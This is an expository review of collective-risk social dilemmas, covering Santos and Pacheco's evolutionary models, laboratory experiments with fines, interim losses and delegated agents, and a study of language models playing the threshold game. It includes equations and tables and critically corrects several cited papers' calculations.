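# Institutional incentives in collective-risk dilemmas: rewards, punishments and pledges when a group must reach a threshold to avert disaster

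## The collective-risk dilemma and the tools used to study it

A collective-risk dilemma is a game in which each member of a group may contribute some of what they have, and all of them risk losing the rest if the contributions fall short of a threshold. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, described the game under that name and had people play it for money. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, turned it into a mathematical model of a population whose members imitate one another, and much of the later theory builds on their model. The practical question is whether fear of the disaster is enough to get a group over the threshold, or whether it also takes smaller groups, fines, rewards, or promises made in advance.

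### One group of six

In one example of a collective-risk dilemma, six players hold 100 units each. Each player decides once whether to pay 10 units towards a common goal. If at least three pay, the group averts disaster and everybody keeps what they have left. If fewer than three pay, there is a one-in-two chance that everybody loses everything. Nobody gets a payment back in either case.

In the notation used from here on, the group size N is 6, the threshold M is 3, the endowment b is 100, the fraction c of it that a contributor pays is 0.1, and the risk r (the probability of loss if the group fails) is 0.5. Santos and Pacheco use the same group size, threshold and cost in their main example and vary the risk from 0 to 1. Players who pay are called cooperators, and those who don't are called defectors.

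| | Three or more contribute | Fewer than three contribute (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b(1 − c) = 90 | b(1 − r − c) = 40 |
| Defector | b = 100 | b(1 − r) = 50 |

The figure of 40 depends on a small modelling choice. Santos and Pacheco describe players as losing their remaining endowment, which would leave a cooperator in a failed group with 45 on average (an even chance of keeping 90). Their formula instead subtracts the full 10 from the defector's average of 50, so a cooperator whom disaster strikes ends up with −10. They and their successors use this formula in their calculations. It is convenient because a cooperator always earns exactly cb less than a defector in the same group.

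Santos and Pacheco conclude from that last fact that rational players who meet the dilemma only once will defect. This does not follow, because the fact compares two different people in one group, whereas a player deciding what to do has to compare her own two options while the other five players' choices stay the same. Suppose two of the five are paying. If she pays too, the group succeeds and she has 90. If she does not, the group fails and she has 50 on average, so she should pay.

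### Why a threshold changes the problem

The standard model of free-riding is the linear public goods game. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give the usual rules in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*. Players contribute to a pool, the pool is multiplied by a factor larger than 1 but smaller than the number of players, and everyone receives an equal share whether or not they paid. With six players and a factor of 3, a payment of 10 becomes 30 and returns 5 to each player, so paying leaves a player 5 worse off than not paying, however many others pay. Yet if all six pay, each ends up 20 better off than if nobody had. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) points out that the only Nash equilibrium of such a game (an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice) is that nobody contributes.

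Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, offer a way to compare games of this kind by listing what a player gains by switching from defection to cooperation for each possible number of other contributors.

| Others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear public goods game | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
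| Collective-risk dilemma | −10 | −10 | +40 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

In the linear game every contribution adds the same benefit, so a player doesn't need to guess what the others will do. In the collective-risk dilemma a contribution benefits no one unless it brings the group to the threshold. Here a player's 10 units matter only if exactly two others contribute, because with fewer the group still falls short and with more it reaches the threshold without her.

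One entry, b(r − c), is positive, but only when the risk r exceeds c, the fraction of the endowment that a contributor gives up (here 10 per cent). Below that, contributing never raises a player's payoff, and the free-rider problem returns.

Above it, the players face two difficulties. The first is coordination. If nobody pays, no single player can improve the outcome by paying, so the group can keep failing to reach the threshold even though all six would prefer success. If exactly three pay, nobody wants to change either, but there are twenty ways to choose three players out of six, and the rules don't single out any of them. The second difficulty is the temptation to free-ride. Each player would rather be one of the three who keep 100 than one of the three who keep 90, but if all six wait for others to pay, the group fails. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of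 Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, stress that contributors invest with no guarantee that the investment will be worthwhile for anyone.

The collective-risk dilemma also differs from a linear public goods game in that contributors prevent a loss rather than produce a gain. This is one reason *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* calls the linear game insufficient for dangerous climate change.

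### Players who copy one another

Twenty-one stable outcomes are too many for a prediction. The evolutionary models avoid this problem by dropping the assumption that players choose by reasoning. Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos (2014), in *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization*, assume instead that players tend to copy others who are doing better. They argue that agreements get renegotiated and that people demonstrably influence one another when they give to public causes. This argument is reasonable for a large population in which many groups face the same problem repeatedly, but weaker for a single group that negotiates once and has nobody else to watch.

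In these models, a population contains Z players, each either a cooperator or a defector. Groups of N form at random, and everyone plays the game. A player's success is her average payoff over all the groups she could have been placed in, so at any moment all cooperators have the same success, fC, and all defectors have the same success, fD. Some players then revise their strategies, and the cycle repeats.

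For a very large population the standard tool is the replicator equation:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(fC − fD)

Here x is the fraction of cooperators and dx/dt is its rate of change. The factor x(1 − x) appears because copying changes x only when a cooperator and a defector meet. This factor is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everyone does the same thing. The difference fC − fD determines whether x rises or falls. The equation comes from biology, where it describes types that reproduce at different rates, but *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) notes that it also describes imitation among peers in the limit of an infinite population.

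In the collective-risk dilemma the difference in success has a compact form, which Santos and Pacheco derive:

fC − fD = b(rΓ − c)

Γ (gamma) is the pivotal probability, the chance that exactly M − 1 of a player's N − 1 partners contribute, so that her own choice decides the outcome. The formula averages the second table over all the groups a player might meet. She always pays cb, and with probability Γ her payment removes an expected loss of rb. For six players and a threshold of three, Γ = 10x²(1 − x)³. When half the population cooperates (x = 1/2), Γ is about 0.31, and at a risk of one half cooperators earn on average 5.6 units more than defectors, so cooperation spreads from there. When nearly everyone defects or nearly everyone cooperates, a player is hardly ever pivotal. The resulting equilibria depend on the level of risk.

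### Small populations and chance

Real negotiations involve a few hundred parties at most, often far fewer, and in populations of that size luck matters. Santos and Pacheco therefore also work with finite populations (50 players in their main example), in which one player at a time reconsiders. She picks another member of the population at random and compares success. The probability that player A adopts the strategy of player B is

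p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(fB − fA)))

where fA and fB are the two players' average payoffs, e is the base of natural logarithms, and β (beta) is the intensity of selection, meaning how strongly payoff differences govern copying. This is the Fermi rule, named after a formula in statistical physics. If both players do equally well, A switches with probability one half. If β is zero she always tosses a coin, and as β grows very large she copies anyone who earns more and nobody who earns less.

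Most studies choose an intermediate β. With payoffs measured in endowments (b = 1) and β = 5, a value that Santos and Pacheco use, a player copies someone whose payoff is higher by a tenth of an endowment about 62 per cent of the time. She still makes the mistake of copying someone whose payoff is lower by the same amount about 38 per cent of the time. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) still use this imitation rule, with essentially the same payoffs, in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, and *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) applies it to cooperation over AI.

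Players also explore, meaning that they sometimes switch strategy without looking at anyone's payoff. Biologists call this mutation. On each turn it happens with a small probability μ (mu), which is 0.01 in Santos and Pacheco's calculations. In a model of governments, it represents everything besides copying that might change a policy, such as an election. Without mutation, a population of all defectors would stay that way forever, because there would be no cooperator to copy.

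Three quantities describe what such a population does.

The gradient of selection is the probability that the next step adds one cooperator minus the probability that it removes one. Where it is positive, cooperation is more likely to grow than to shrink; where it is negative, the reverse. For copying alone, in a population with k cooperators, it is

G(k) = (k/Z) × ((Z − k)/Z) × tanh(β(fC − fD)/2)

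The first two factors are the shares of cooperators and defectors. The function tanh (the hyperbolic tangent) has the same sign as the payoff difference and levels off at −1 and 1. In a very large population, the replicator equation's dx/dt serves the same purpose. A gradient shows only the likely direction of change, so a small population can drift against it for a while and may by chance cross a region where every step was more likely to go the other way.

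For that reason, modellers also report the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the population spends, over the long run, with each number of cooperators from zero to Z. Once players explore, any composition can eventually lead to any other, so the long-run shares no longer depend on where the population began. The modeller finds these shares by writing down the probability of every one-step change and solving for the distribution that another step leaves unchanged. The stationary distribution does not show how long the population takes to approach these shares. This matters when the disaster has a date, because a population may need an extremely long run of imitation to get away from a bad start.

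Group achievement turns all this into a success rate. For each composition of the population, work out what fraction of randomly formed groups would contain at least M cooperators. Then average those fractions, giving each composition the weight that it has in the stationary distribution:

ηG = Σ p(k) × a(k)

Here ηG is group achievement, p(k) is the share of time with k cooperators, a(k) is the fraction of groups that succeed when there are k cooperators, and Σ is the sum over k from 0 to Z.

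Populations with the same average level of cooperation can differ widely in group achievement, the share of groups that reach the threshold. In a population of 50 players, with groups of six and a threshold of three cooperators, about 14 per cent of groups succeed if 12 players always cooperate. If the population instead spends half its time with 24 cooperators and half with none, the average is still 12, but group achievement rises to about 31 per cent because contributions made at the same time are more likely to reach the threshold.

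### Rewards, punishments and institutions

In this literature, an institution is any body that rewards cooperators by raising their payoffs or punishes defectors by lowering theirs. The disaster, by contrast, strikes cooperators and defectors alike. In the models, rewards and punishments change the difference fC − fD, and through it the gradient, the stationary distribution and group achievement.

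In the group of six, a certain fine of more than 10 units for every defector would make contributing the better choice whatever the others did. A certain reward of the same size for every contributor would have the same effect. The problem is harder when the incentive is smaller or uncertain, or when someone in the game has to pay for it. Some models assume a budget, while others make the institution depend on the players. Pacheco and colleagues add a type of player who contributes to the common goal and also pays a tax to a body that fines defectors. The body acts only if the number of taxpayers reaches a minimum, called a quorum. Funding the institution is then a second threshold problem, in which players who contribute to the goal but don't pay the tax free-ride on those who do. An institution may be local, acting within a single group, or global, acting on the whole population.

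Most of these researchers had climate agreements in mind, and the dilemma fits them closely in several respects. A country that cuts its emissions bears the cost, while all countries share the benefit. The United Nations climate convention sets the aim of keeping greenhouse gases below a dangerous level, and a working paper co-written by Scott Barrett interprets this as implying a critical concentration, with relative safety below it and possible catastrophe above it. Many treaties also have a more literal threshold, a minimum number of ratifications needed before they take effect. Countries that do not contribute have faced little threat of punishment, which is why Pacheco and colleagues ask whether sanctions would help and at what scale.

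The basic model is less realistic in other respects. It treats all players as alike, though countries differ enormously in wealth and emissions. It also makes contributions all or nothing and leaves out communication, whereas countries can do a little or a lot and talk to each other before they act. Santos and Pacheco acknowledge that the model may be only a "bare metaphor" for such problems.

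## Experiments with people and artificial agents

### The original experiment

Milinski and colleagues gave players in groups of six €40 each and had them play ten rounds. In every round each player privately put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, and afterwards everyone saw the individual payments. If the account held at least €120 at the end, all six kept what they had left. If it held less, they lost all their remaining money with a probability they knew from the start. That probability was 90 per cent for ten groups, 50 per cent for another ten and 10 per cent for the last ten.

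Players can give different amounts, so the threshold here is a sum of money rather than a number of contributors. An equal split of the target is €20 each, or €2 a round, which is half the endowment (c = 0.5). If a player expects the other five to give this fair share, €100 in total, the group succeeds only if she gives €20 as well. Any smaller contribution is wasted, so her two sensible options are to give €20 or nothing.

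| Risk of loss | She gives €20 | She gives nothing (average) | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | keeps €20 | keeps €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | keeps €20 | keeps €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | keeps €20 | keeps €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 per cent risk of loss, the groups failed to reach the target, but this made financial sense because six players who all give nothing keep €36 each on average. At 50 per cent, giving nothing and reaching the target both leave each player with an average of €20. Anyone who dislikes gambling should then prefer the certain €20 from reaching the target, but nine out of ten groups missed it. The groups departed most clearly from their financial interest at 90 per cent, where half of them failed even though paying leaves a player with five times as much on average as not paying.

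Distrust of the other players does not explain this well, because a player who is sure that the group will fail should give nothing, and the failing groups gave a great deal. Abou Chakra and Traulsen point out that these groups narrowly missed the threshold, which is about the worst possible result. Each member has paid nearly €20 and keeps, on average, only about €2 of the rest, less than if nobody had paid.

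With only ten groups per condition, the 50 per cent success rate at high risk is a rough estimate. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, ran the same game at 90 per cent risk with twelve groups of people, and eight succeeded.

### Fines for free-riders, and losses for everyone

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) added a fine in *Deterrence through punishment can resolve collective risk dilemmas in carbon emission games*. They recruited 720 students at Wenzhou University in China and put them in groups of two, five or ten. (The paper reports 232 groups, but its breakdown adds up to 200, which also fits the number of students.) Each player had 20 units and could give 0, 1 or 2 in each of ten rounds. A fair share was 10 in total. In most sessions, a group that missed its target faced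 a 50 per cent chance of losing everything.

In each round, the computer had a preset probability of taking 3 units from every player who had given nothing. Each fine cost 1 unit to impose, split equally among all group members. The experimenters varied the probability of the fine but not its size, so their statement that larger groups need larger fines really means that larger groups need more likely fines.

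Without fines, players in groups of five gave 4.8 units each on average, and about one group in ten succeeded, as in the original experiment at the same risk. A player who gives 4.8 units in a failing group keeps 7.6 on average. She would have kept 10 if everyone had given their fair share, and 10 on average if no one had given anything. When the fine was certain, average contributions rose to the fair share or slightly above in groups of every size, and no group of ten failed. That last result comes from only a few groups, since just 16 groups of ten took part across all the conditions.

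Between these extremes, the fine deterred free-riding less than expected from the payoffs. In a group of five, a player who gives nothing loses 3.2 units whenever the fine is imposed (the fine itself plus her fifth of the cost of imposing it), while giving the fair share costs 1. Giving 1 is therefore the better choice in any round, whatever the others do, once the chance of a fine exceeds about 31 per cent. Jiang and colleagues put the break-even point at about 16 per cent, but they compare a group of free-riders with a group of fair sharers instead of comparing one player's two options. A 60 per cent chance is well above both figures, yet players still gave nothing in roughly three out of ten decisions at that level, and free-riding dropped sharply only when the chance reached 80 per cent.

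Jiang and colleagues attribute this to an irrational underestimate of the risk, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Whenever a player gave nothing, they asked her whether she expected a fine. The share of yes answers was always below the true probability, with the widest gap at around 60 per cent.

The question went only to players who had just chosen to risk a fine. Players who expected a fine had more reason to pay, and those who paid were not asked. A yes-or-no question also measures probabilities badly, because a player who correctly puts the chance of a fine at 20 per cent will always answer no. The players' choices are better evidence that an uncertain fine deters less than its average cost would suggest.

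The fine also made the most generous players less generous. As the fine became more likely, fewer players gave nothing, but fewer also gave 2 units. When it was certain, 87 per cent of players in groups of ten gave exactly the fair share.

A loss that falls on the whole group seems to work differently. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti (2026) had 540 students in Nottingham play the original game at 90 per cent risk, using pounds instead of euros. They gave 60 of the 90 groups interim targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the final sum by rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8. In 30 of these groups, every member lost £1 for each target missed. In the other 30, the loss rose from £1 to £4, £8 and £16. Meeting the interim targets cost nothing extra because the payments also counted towards the final target.

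Only nine groups met all four interim targets under the constant loss, and twelve did under the rising loss. Contributions rose before each deadline and fell afterward, and about as many groups reached the final target as in the 30 control groups. Interim losses create more points at which a contribution may be decisive, but they take the same amount from everyone, so free-riders keep their advantage over their partners. Jiang and colleagues' fine removed that advantage. The payoffs therefore give a reason to expect the two measures to have different effects, but the experiments differ in too many other ways (country, stakes, risk of loss) to be compared directly.

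Milinski and Innocenti blame the failures on "extortioners", a term from the theory of repeated two-player games for someone whose strategy secures an unfair share whatever the other player does. They apply it to anyone who gave less than £20 in total, 190 of the 540 players. Groups with more extortioners failed more often. This is partly arithmetic, since a group can miss £120 only if somebody gives less than £20. A low total also doesn't show whether a player meant to force the others to pay or simply gave up. The better evidence is that a player's first-round payment already correlated with her final total (0.53 to 0.61, depending on the condition). Some people apparently arrive intending to give little, and the prospect of shared losses hardly changes what they do.

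### Delegating the decision

Fernández Domingos and colleagues asked whether people do better when they have to settle on a plan beforehand. Besides the twelve groups who played for themselves, they ran fifteen groups in which each person chose one of five simple programs to play all ten rounds. Three of the programs always gave 0, 2 or 4. The fourth gave only if the other members' total in the previous round was 10 or less, and the fifth only if it was 10 or more. The programs were labelled with neutral letters. In eight more groups, people set their program's rules by choosing a first payment, a trigger level, and what to give when the others' payments were above, at or below that level.

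Thirteen of the fifteen groups using ready-made programs reached the target, as did seven of the eight using customised ones and eight of the twelve in which people played directly. These samples are too small to establish that delegation helped. If it made no difference, at least four of the seven failures would fall among the twelve groups playing directly about one time in six by chance.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that a delegate works as a commitment device, because its owner cannot lose her nerve partway through the game or retaliate against someone who underpays. If so, planning ahead may matter more than using a machine. They cite an earlier experiment by de Melo in which people behaved just as fairly when they wrote down their moves for every situation in advance, with no mention of programming an agent. The programs also stopped paying automatically once the group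 had reached its target, which kept their owners from wasting money on further contributions.

Groups that mixed people with programs showed no such gain. When three people played alongside three programs taken from successful groups, 11 of 16 groups succeeded. In the groups that failed, 80 per cent of the people thought humans had contributed more, although the programs had contributed very slightly more. Most of those who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time.

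### Language models in the same game

Few studies have put language models into a collective-risk dilemma. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, describe three earlier ones, including a comparison of 35 open models at a single level of risk. Their study uses the rules of the original experiment and is much larger, with 3,950 games and five commercial models. In the main part, six copies of one model played ten games together at each of eleven levels of risk, from 0% to 100%.

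| Model | Average paid at zero risk (of 40) | Games that reached the target | Average expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The best possible average payoff is 25.5, which requires contributing nothing when the risk is below one half and exactly the fair share when it is above. No model came close to this pattern. Four of the five contributed about the fair share at every positive risk, and four of the five contributed even when there was no risk. Success rates alone would not show most of this, since Grok 4.20 always reached the target but kept almost nothing. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups missed a target they would have reached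 by contributing 2 again.

Human groups did respond to risk, reaching the target half the time when the risk was 90 per cent and never when it was 10. The models' failure to respond may partly reflect the standard prompt, which told them that the group "must" reach the target and never said what the player should want. When Huynh and colleagues stated that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid almost nothing at zero risk, though they still paid the fair share at 10 per cent. Only GPT-5.6 Luna then paid more at higher positive risks, giving 7.7 units at 10 per cent and 20.1 at 90. Extreme risk aversion could explain steady payments at any positive risk, but not payments at zero risk. The results may also not carry over to the strongest systems, because the models tested are suited to cheap large-scale use and two were versions without extended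 reasoning.

Groups that mixed different models were fragile. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. If players split the target exactly equally, the group falls short when one of them stops contributing a round early. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20, which tended to contribute more than necessary, could still reach the target with the same partner.

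### From the laboratory to the evolutionary models

Experiments can test the role of payoffs in the evolutionary models, such as whether groups succeed more often when the risk rises or when a fine makes defection expensive. They can also isolate the effect of changing a single rule. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, letting players communicate improved results. Other experiments add pledges, and Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold.

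In the ten-round game, unlike in the basic model, a player can wait to see what the others do. In Abou Chakra and Traulsen's evolutionary simulations of this game, players who held back early and made up the difference later did better than those who contributed a constant fair share. Most players in Fernández Domingos and colleagues' human groups similarly waited and compensated towards the end.

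These experiments leave the imitation process almost entirely untested. Participants see only their own group, usually play once, and never get the chance to copy somebody who earned more in another group. Researchers therefore cannot infer from their choices how strongly payoffs drive copying, how often people explore, or what mixture of strategies a population would settle into. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* draws on two longer experiments in Spain, in which groups of six faced a new decision every day for 28 days, but that is still short compared with the time covered by the models' long-run averages. The stakes are also small. The most a player can lose is €40 that the experimenters gave her an hour earlier, which is a weak substitute for a disaster that destroys what people already own.

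Huynh and colleagues come closest to combining the two approaches. They measured what each language model earned in mixed groups, then used those payoffs to simulate agents copying one another by the Fermi rule. With a population of six (Z = 6), everyone is in the same group, so whoever contributes least always earns most. Copying then favoured Qwen3-235B, and at 90 per cent risk the expected success rate was 47 per cent, against 76 per cent for models picked at random. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, because agents could also copy members of other groups that had succeeded. The favoured model changed at a population of seven or eight, but this depended on fairly strong selection and on which models were available to copy.

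## How risk makes cooperation sustainable

When players copy those who do better, cooperation spreads only while cooperators earn more than defectors. Santos and Pacheco show that this can happen without fines, rewards or promises if the risk of disaster is high enough and enough players already cooperate.

### Why only pivotal players count

Cooperators earn fC − fD = b(rΓ − c) more than defectors on average, because a contribution always costs cb but saves an expected rb only when exactly M − 1 partners contribute. In a very large population with a fraction x of cooperators, the general formula for this pivotal probability is

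Γ(x) = [(N − 1)! / ((M − 1)! (N − M)!)] × x^(M−1) × (1 − x)^(N−M)

The term in square brackets counts the ways to pick M − 1 contributors from N − 1 partners.

Risk also lowers the payoffs of everyone in a failing group, but cooperators and defectors lose the same amount, and imitation depends only on payoff differences. A population can therefore suffer repeated disasters without cooperation spreading if cooperators are so rare that hardly anyone is ever pivotal.

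### Zero or two equilibria

Cooperators and defectors earn the same when Γ(x) = c/r, which is where the curve Γ meets a horizontal line at height c/r. The slope of Γ has the same sign as (M − 1) − (N − 1)x, so for any threshold M between 1 and N, the curve rises from zero to a single peak at x = (M − 1)/(N − 1) and then falls back to zero.

If the line passes above the hill, defectors always earn more and cooperation dies out from any starting point. If it cuts through the hill, it does so twice. The left-hand crossing is the coordination barrier, xL. Just below it cooperators earn less than defectors and dwindle, and just above it they earn more and spread. The right-hand crossing is the coexistence point, xR. Beyond it so many players contribute that one more is rarely needed, and defection pays again, so the population returns to xR from either side. (If the line just touches the peak,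 there is one equilibrium, and it is unstable. The main text of the 2011 paper muddles these cases, but the proof in its methods section has them right.)

With N = 6, M = 3 and c = 0.1, Γ peaks at x = 0.4, where it equals 10 × 0.4² × 0.6³ = 0.3456. Cooperation is therefore possible only if r exceeds 0.1/0.3456, or about 0.29. Below this critical risk, cooperation requires another incentive.

| Risk r | c/r | Barrier xL | Coexistence point xR | Groups that succeed at xR | Average payoff at xR (b = 100) |
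|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | none | none | – | 75 (all defect) |
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 58% | 83 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 86% | 87 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 95% | 88 |

Players who are certain to lose everything if their group fails (r = 1) end up richer on average than players who face a one-in-four chance of that loss, because the higher risk makes most groups succeed. This holds only if the population starts with enough cooperators to be above the barrier. At r = 1, a population that starts with 10 per cent cooperators is below it and loses everything.

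The height of the barrier depends on the assumption that contributors lose cb even when disaster strikes. If disaster took only what players had left after contributing, then contributing to a group that missed the threshold would reduce a player's expected payoff by less as the risk rose, and not at all at r = 1. The barrier would fall from 0.20 to 0.13 at r = 0.5 and disappear at r = 1. The coexistence points would hardly move, so the existence of a stable mixture depends less on this assumption than the difficulty of reaching it does.

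### How chance carries a small population over the barrier

In a finite population, a cooperator and a defector in the same group face the same outcome, so risk can favour the cooperator only when the two are in different groups. The risk term in the payoff difference is therefore multiplied by (Z − N)/(Z − 1), which is about 0.9 for Z = 50 and N = 6. In a population with only one group, risk gives cooperators no advantage, and copying always favours defectors. In the population of 50, the critical risk rises to about 0.31. At r = 1, the barrier lies between 7 and 8 cooperators and the coexistence point between 35 and 36.

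If all 50 players defect at r = 1, a 1 per cent exploration rate produces a cooperator about once in every hundred turns. She earns only a tenth of an endowment less than the others, so at Santos and Pacheco's intensity of selection (β = 5) copying is 1.65 times as likely to remove her as to add a second cooperator. Those odds are modest enough that a short run of luck can bring the population to eight cooperators. From there, copying is more likely to add cooperators than to remove them, by up to three to one. The reverse change is much harder, because the population would have to lose nearly thirty cooperators against those odds.

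The stationary distributions reflect this asymmetry. Solving the model with these values gives the following long-run behaviour.

| Risk r | Most frequent number of cooperators | Group achievement | Average wait, from all defecting to 20 cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 2% | – |
| 0.50 | 30 | 72% | about 155 turns per player |
| 1.00 | 35 | 94% | about 60 turns per player |

The population still spends about a tenth of its time below the barrier at r = 0.5, but practically none at r = 1.

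Santos and Pacheco conclude that chance makes the barrier irrelevant. This holds for the long-run shares at high risk, but the barrier still affects how long it takes to reach them. If each player is a government that reconsiders its climate policy once a year, sixty turns take sixty years, and most groups fail during that time. More exploration would shorten the wait, but nobody has measured how often governments explore in this sense.

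### What rational players would do

In a one-shot game, outcomes in which exactly M players contribute are stable whenever r exceeds c. Santos and Pacheco overlook these outcomes when they remark that rational players will defect. *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (2021) uses the term "cooperative Nash equilibrium" for an equilibrium in which the project succeeds. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) finds that a two-player recycling game with variable contributions also has two kinds of equilibrium, one in which nobody contributes and one in which contributions meet the threshold exactly.

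The one-shot game is also closer to the evolutionary model than the remark suggests. Suppose each of the six players contributes with probability x. This is an equilibrium when contributing and defecting have the same expected payoff, which again means Γ(x) = c/r. So the barrier and the coexistence point are also equilibria of the one-shot game. At r = 0.5, rational players could settle on contributing with probability 0.63, or with probability 0.20, which would leave them worse off.

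Between r = 0.10 and r = 0.29 the two approaches do give different results, but a rational group could succeed where a population of imitators could not, which is the opposite of what Santos and Pacheco propose. At r = 0.2, three designated contributors would each keep 90 units by contributing and only 80 on average by withdrawing. Imitators could not rely on this arrangement because their groups form at random and nobody can arrange who will contribute. Imitation helps explain how a population might arrive at one equilibrium rather than another, but it isn't needed to explain why anyone would contribute at all.

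### Perceived and actual risk

In Santos and Pacheco's equations, r is the actual probability that players lose their endowments, and players copy those who earned more. Santos and Pacheco often call r the perception of risk, and argue that people who perceive a higher risk are more likely to act, but the players in their model don't perceive risk. A population that had never heard of the danger would behave in the same way as a well-informed one if it had the same losses to learn from.

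Separating perceived risk from actual risk changes the conclusions. Suppose players copy whoever they believe will do better, given the risk they perceive, while the actual risk determines what they lose. If they perceive a risk of 0.25 when disaster is certain, cooperation dies out and everybody loses everything. If they perceive certain disaster when the actual risk is 0.25, about 74 per cent cooperate and the average player keeps about 91 units out of 100. If they had judged that risk correctly, all would have defected and kept 75 on average.

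The distinction matters most for a disaster that can happen only once. The average payoff across many failed groups includes the losses of the groups that disaster struck. Before a single global disaster, there are no losses to observe, and defectors in every group are visibly ahead by cb. Players who copy visible success would therefore defect, and players can take the risk into account only if they already believe in it.

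In Zhou and colleagues' model, the risk in each game is a random number between 0 and 1. Some players always cooperate, some always defect, and adaptive players pay a fee to learn the risk and cooperate only if it reaches their tolerance threshold. In a population of 60, with the same group size, threshold and cost as before, adaptive players do best when the fee is low and their tolerance is near 0.5. Compared with a population without them, they raise group achievement when their tolerance is 0.2 and lower it when their tolerance is 0.6 or 0.8.

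This is partly arithmetic, since a player with a tolerance of 0.2 cooperates in 80 per cent of games and one with a tolerance of 0.8 in only 20 per cent. But it also shows that the tolerance that is best for the adaptive players differs from the one that is best for their groups. In Zhou and colleagues' model, anyone who pays the fee learns the true risk, and they leave errors of judgement to future work.

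### Risk that depends on the shortfall

In the basic model, a group that misses its threshold by one contributor faces the same risk as a group in which nobody contributes. In *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas*, Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) instead let the risk grow with the shortfall. Their players occupy a 100 × 100 square grid. Each forms a group of five with her four nearest neighbours and also belongs to the groups centred on those neighbours. A group with S contributors and a target T faces a risk of tanh[(T − S)h] if S is below T, and none otherwise, where h sets how steeply the risk climbs. For a target of 4.5, which requires all five members to contribute, the risks are as follows.

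| Contributors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.1 | 42% | 34% | 24% | 15% | 5% | 0 |
| h = 0.8 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 83% | 38% | 0 |
| h = 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A contribution is now worth b times the amount by which it lowers the risk. When contributing costs a fifth of the endowment, no contribution is worth its cost at h = 0.1, because each lowers the risk by at most 10 percentage points, and everyone on the grid ends up defecting. At h = 10, only the fifth contribution has any value, and defectors dominate again. At h = 0.8, the fourth contribution lowers the risk by 45 points and the fifth by 38, and cooperators take over the grid. Cooperators on the edge of a cooperating cluster belong to some groups that fall short, but they still do better than the defectors just outside the cluster, so it keeps growing.

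With more modest targets, Chen and colleagues find that steeper risk is generally better. They attribute this to stronger feedback between a group's performance and its risk, but raising h also raises the overall level of risk. At h = 0.1, even a group with no contributors will probably escape disaster. Some of the benefit must therefore come from higher overall risk, which the basic model already predicts. The finding for very demanding targets is more informative, because there a higher risk for groups that nearly succeed makes cooperation collapse.

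### Risk that changes over time

Successful cooperation may also lower the danger that motivated it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game*, add a second equation to the replicator equation:

dr/dt = r(1 − r)[u(1 − x) − x]

Defectors raise the risk and cooperators lower it, and u measures the strength of the first effect relative to the second. The risk stays constant when the fraction of cooperators, x, equals u/(1 + u). With the usual values (N = 6, M = 3, c = 0.1), the outcome depends on which side of the hill this point lies on.

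For u = 2, the point is x = 0.67, to the right of the peak at 0.4, and the population can settle there with a risk of about 0.61. An extra cooperator on this side makes the others less likely to be pivotal, so deviations correct themselves. At u = 2/3, the point coincides with the peak, and cooperation and risk cycle. At u = 0.5, the point is to the left of the peak, where an extra defector makes the remaining cooperators less likely to be pivotal, and cooperation collapses. Cooperation therefore fails when cooperators are most effective at reducing the risk, because the risk starts to fall while there are still too few cooperators to form a stable mixture. At u = 4, the risk rises to 1, and a population that starts with enough cooperators ends at the coexistence point of 0.74.

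In all these cases, universal defection is also stable at maximum risk. A population that starts with 10 per cent cooperators never recovers at any level of risk, because the barrier is 12 per cent even when loss is certain.

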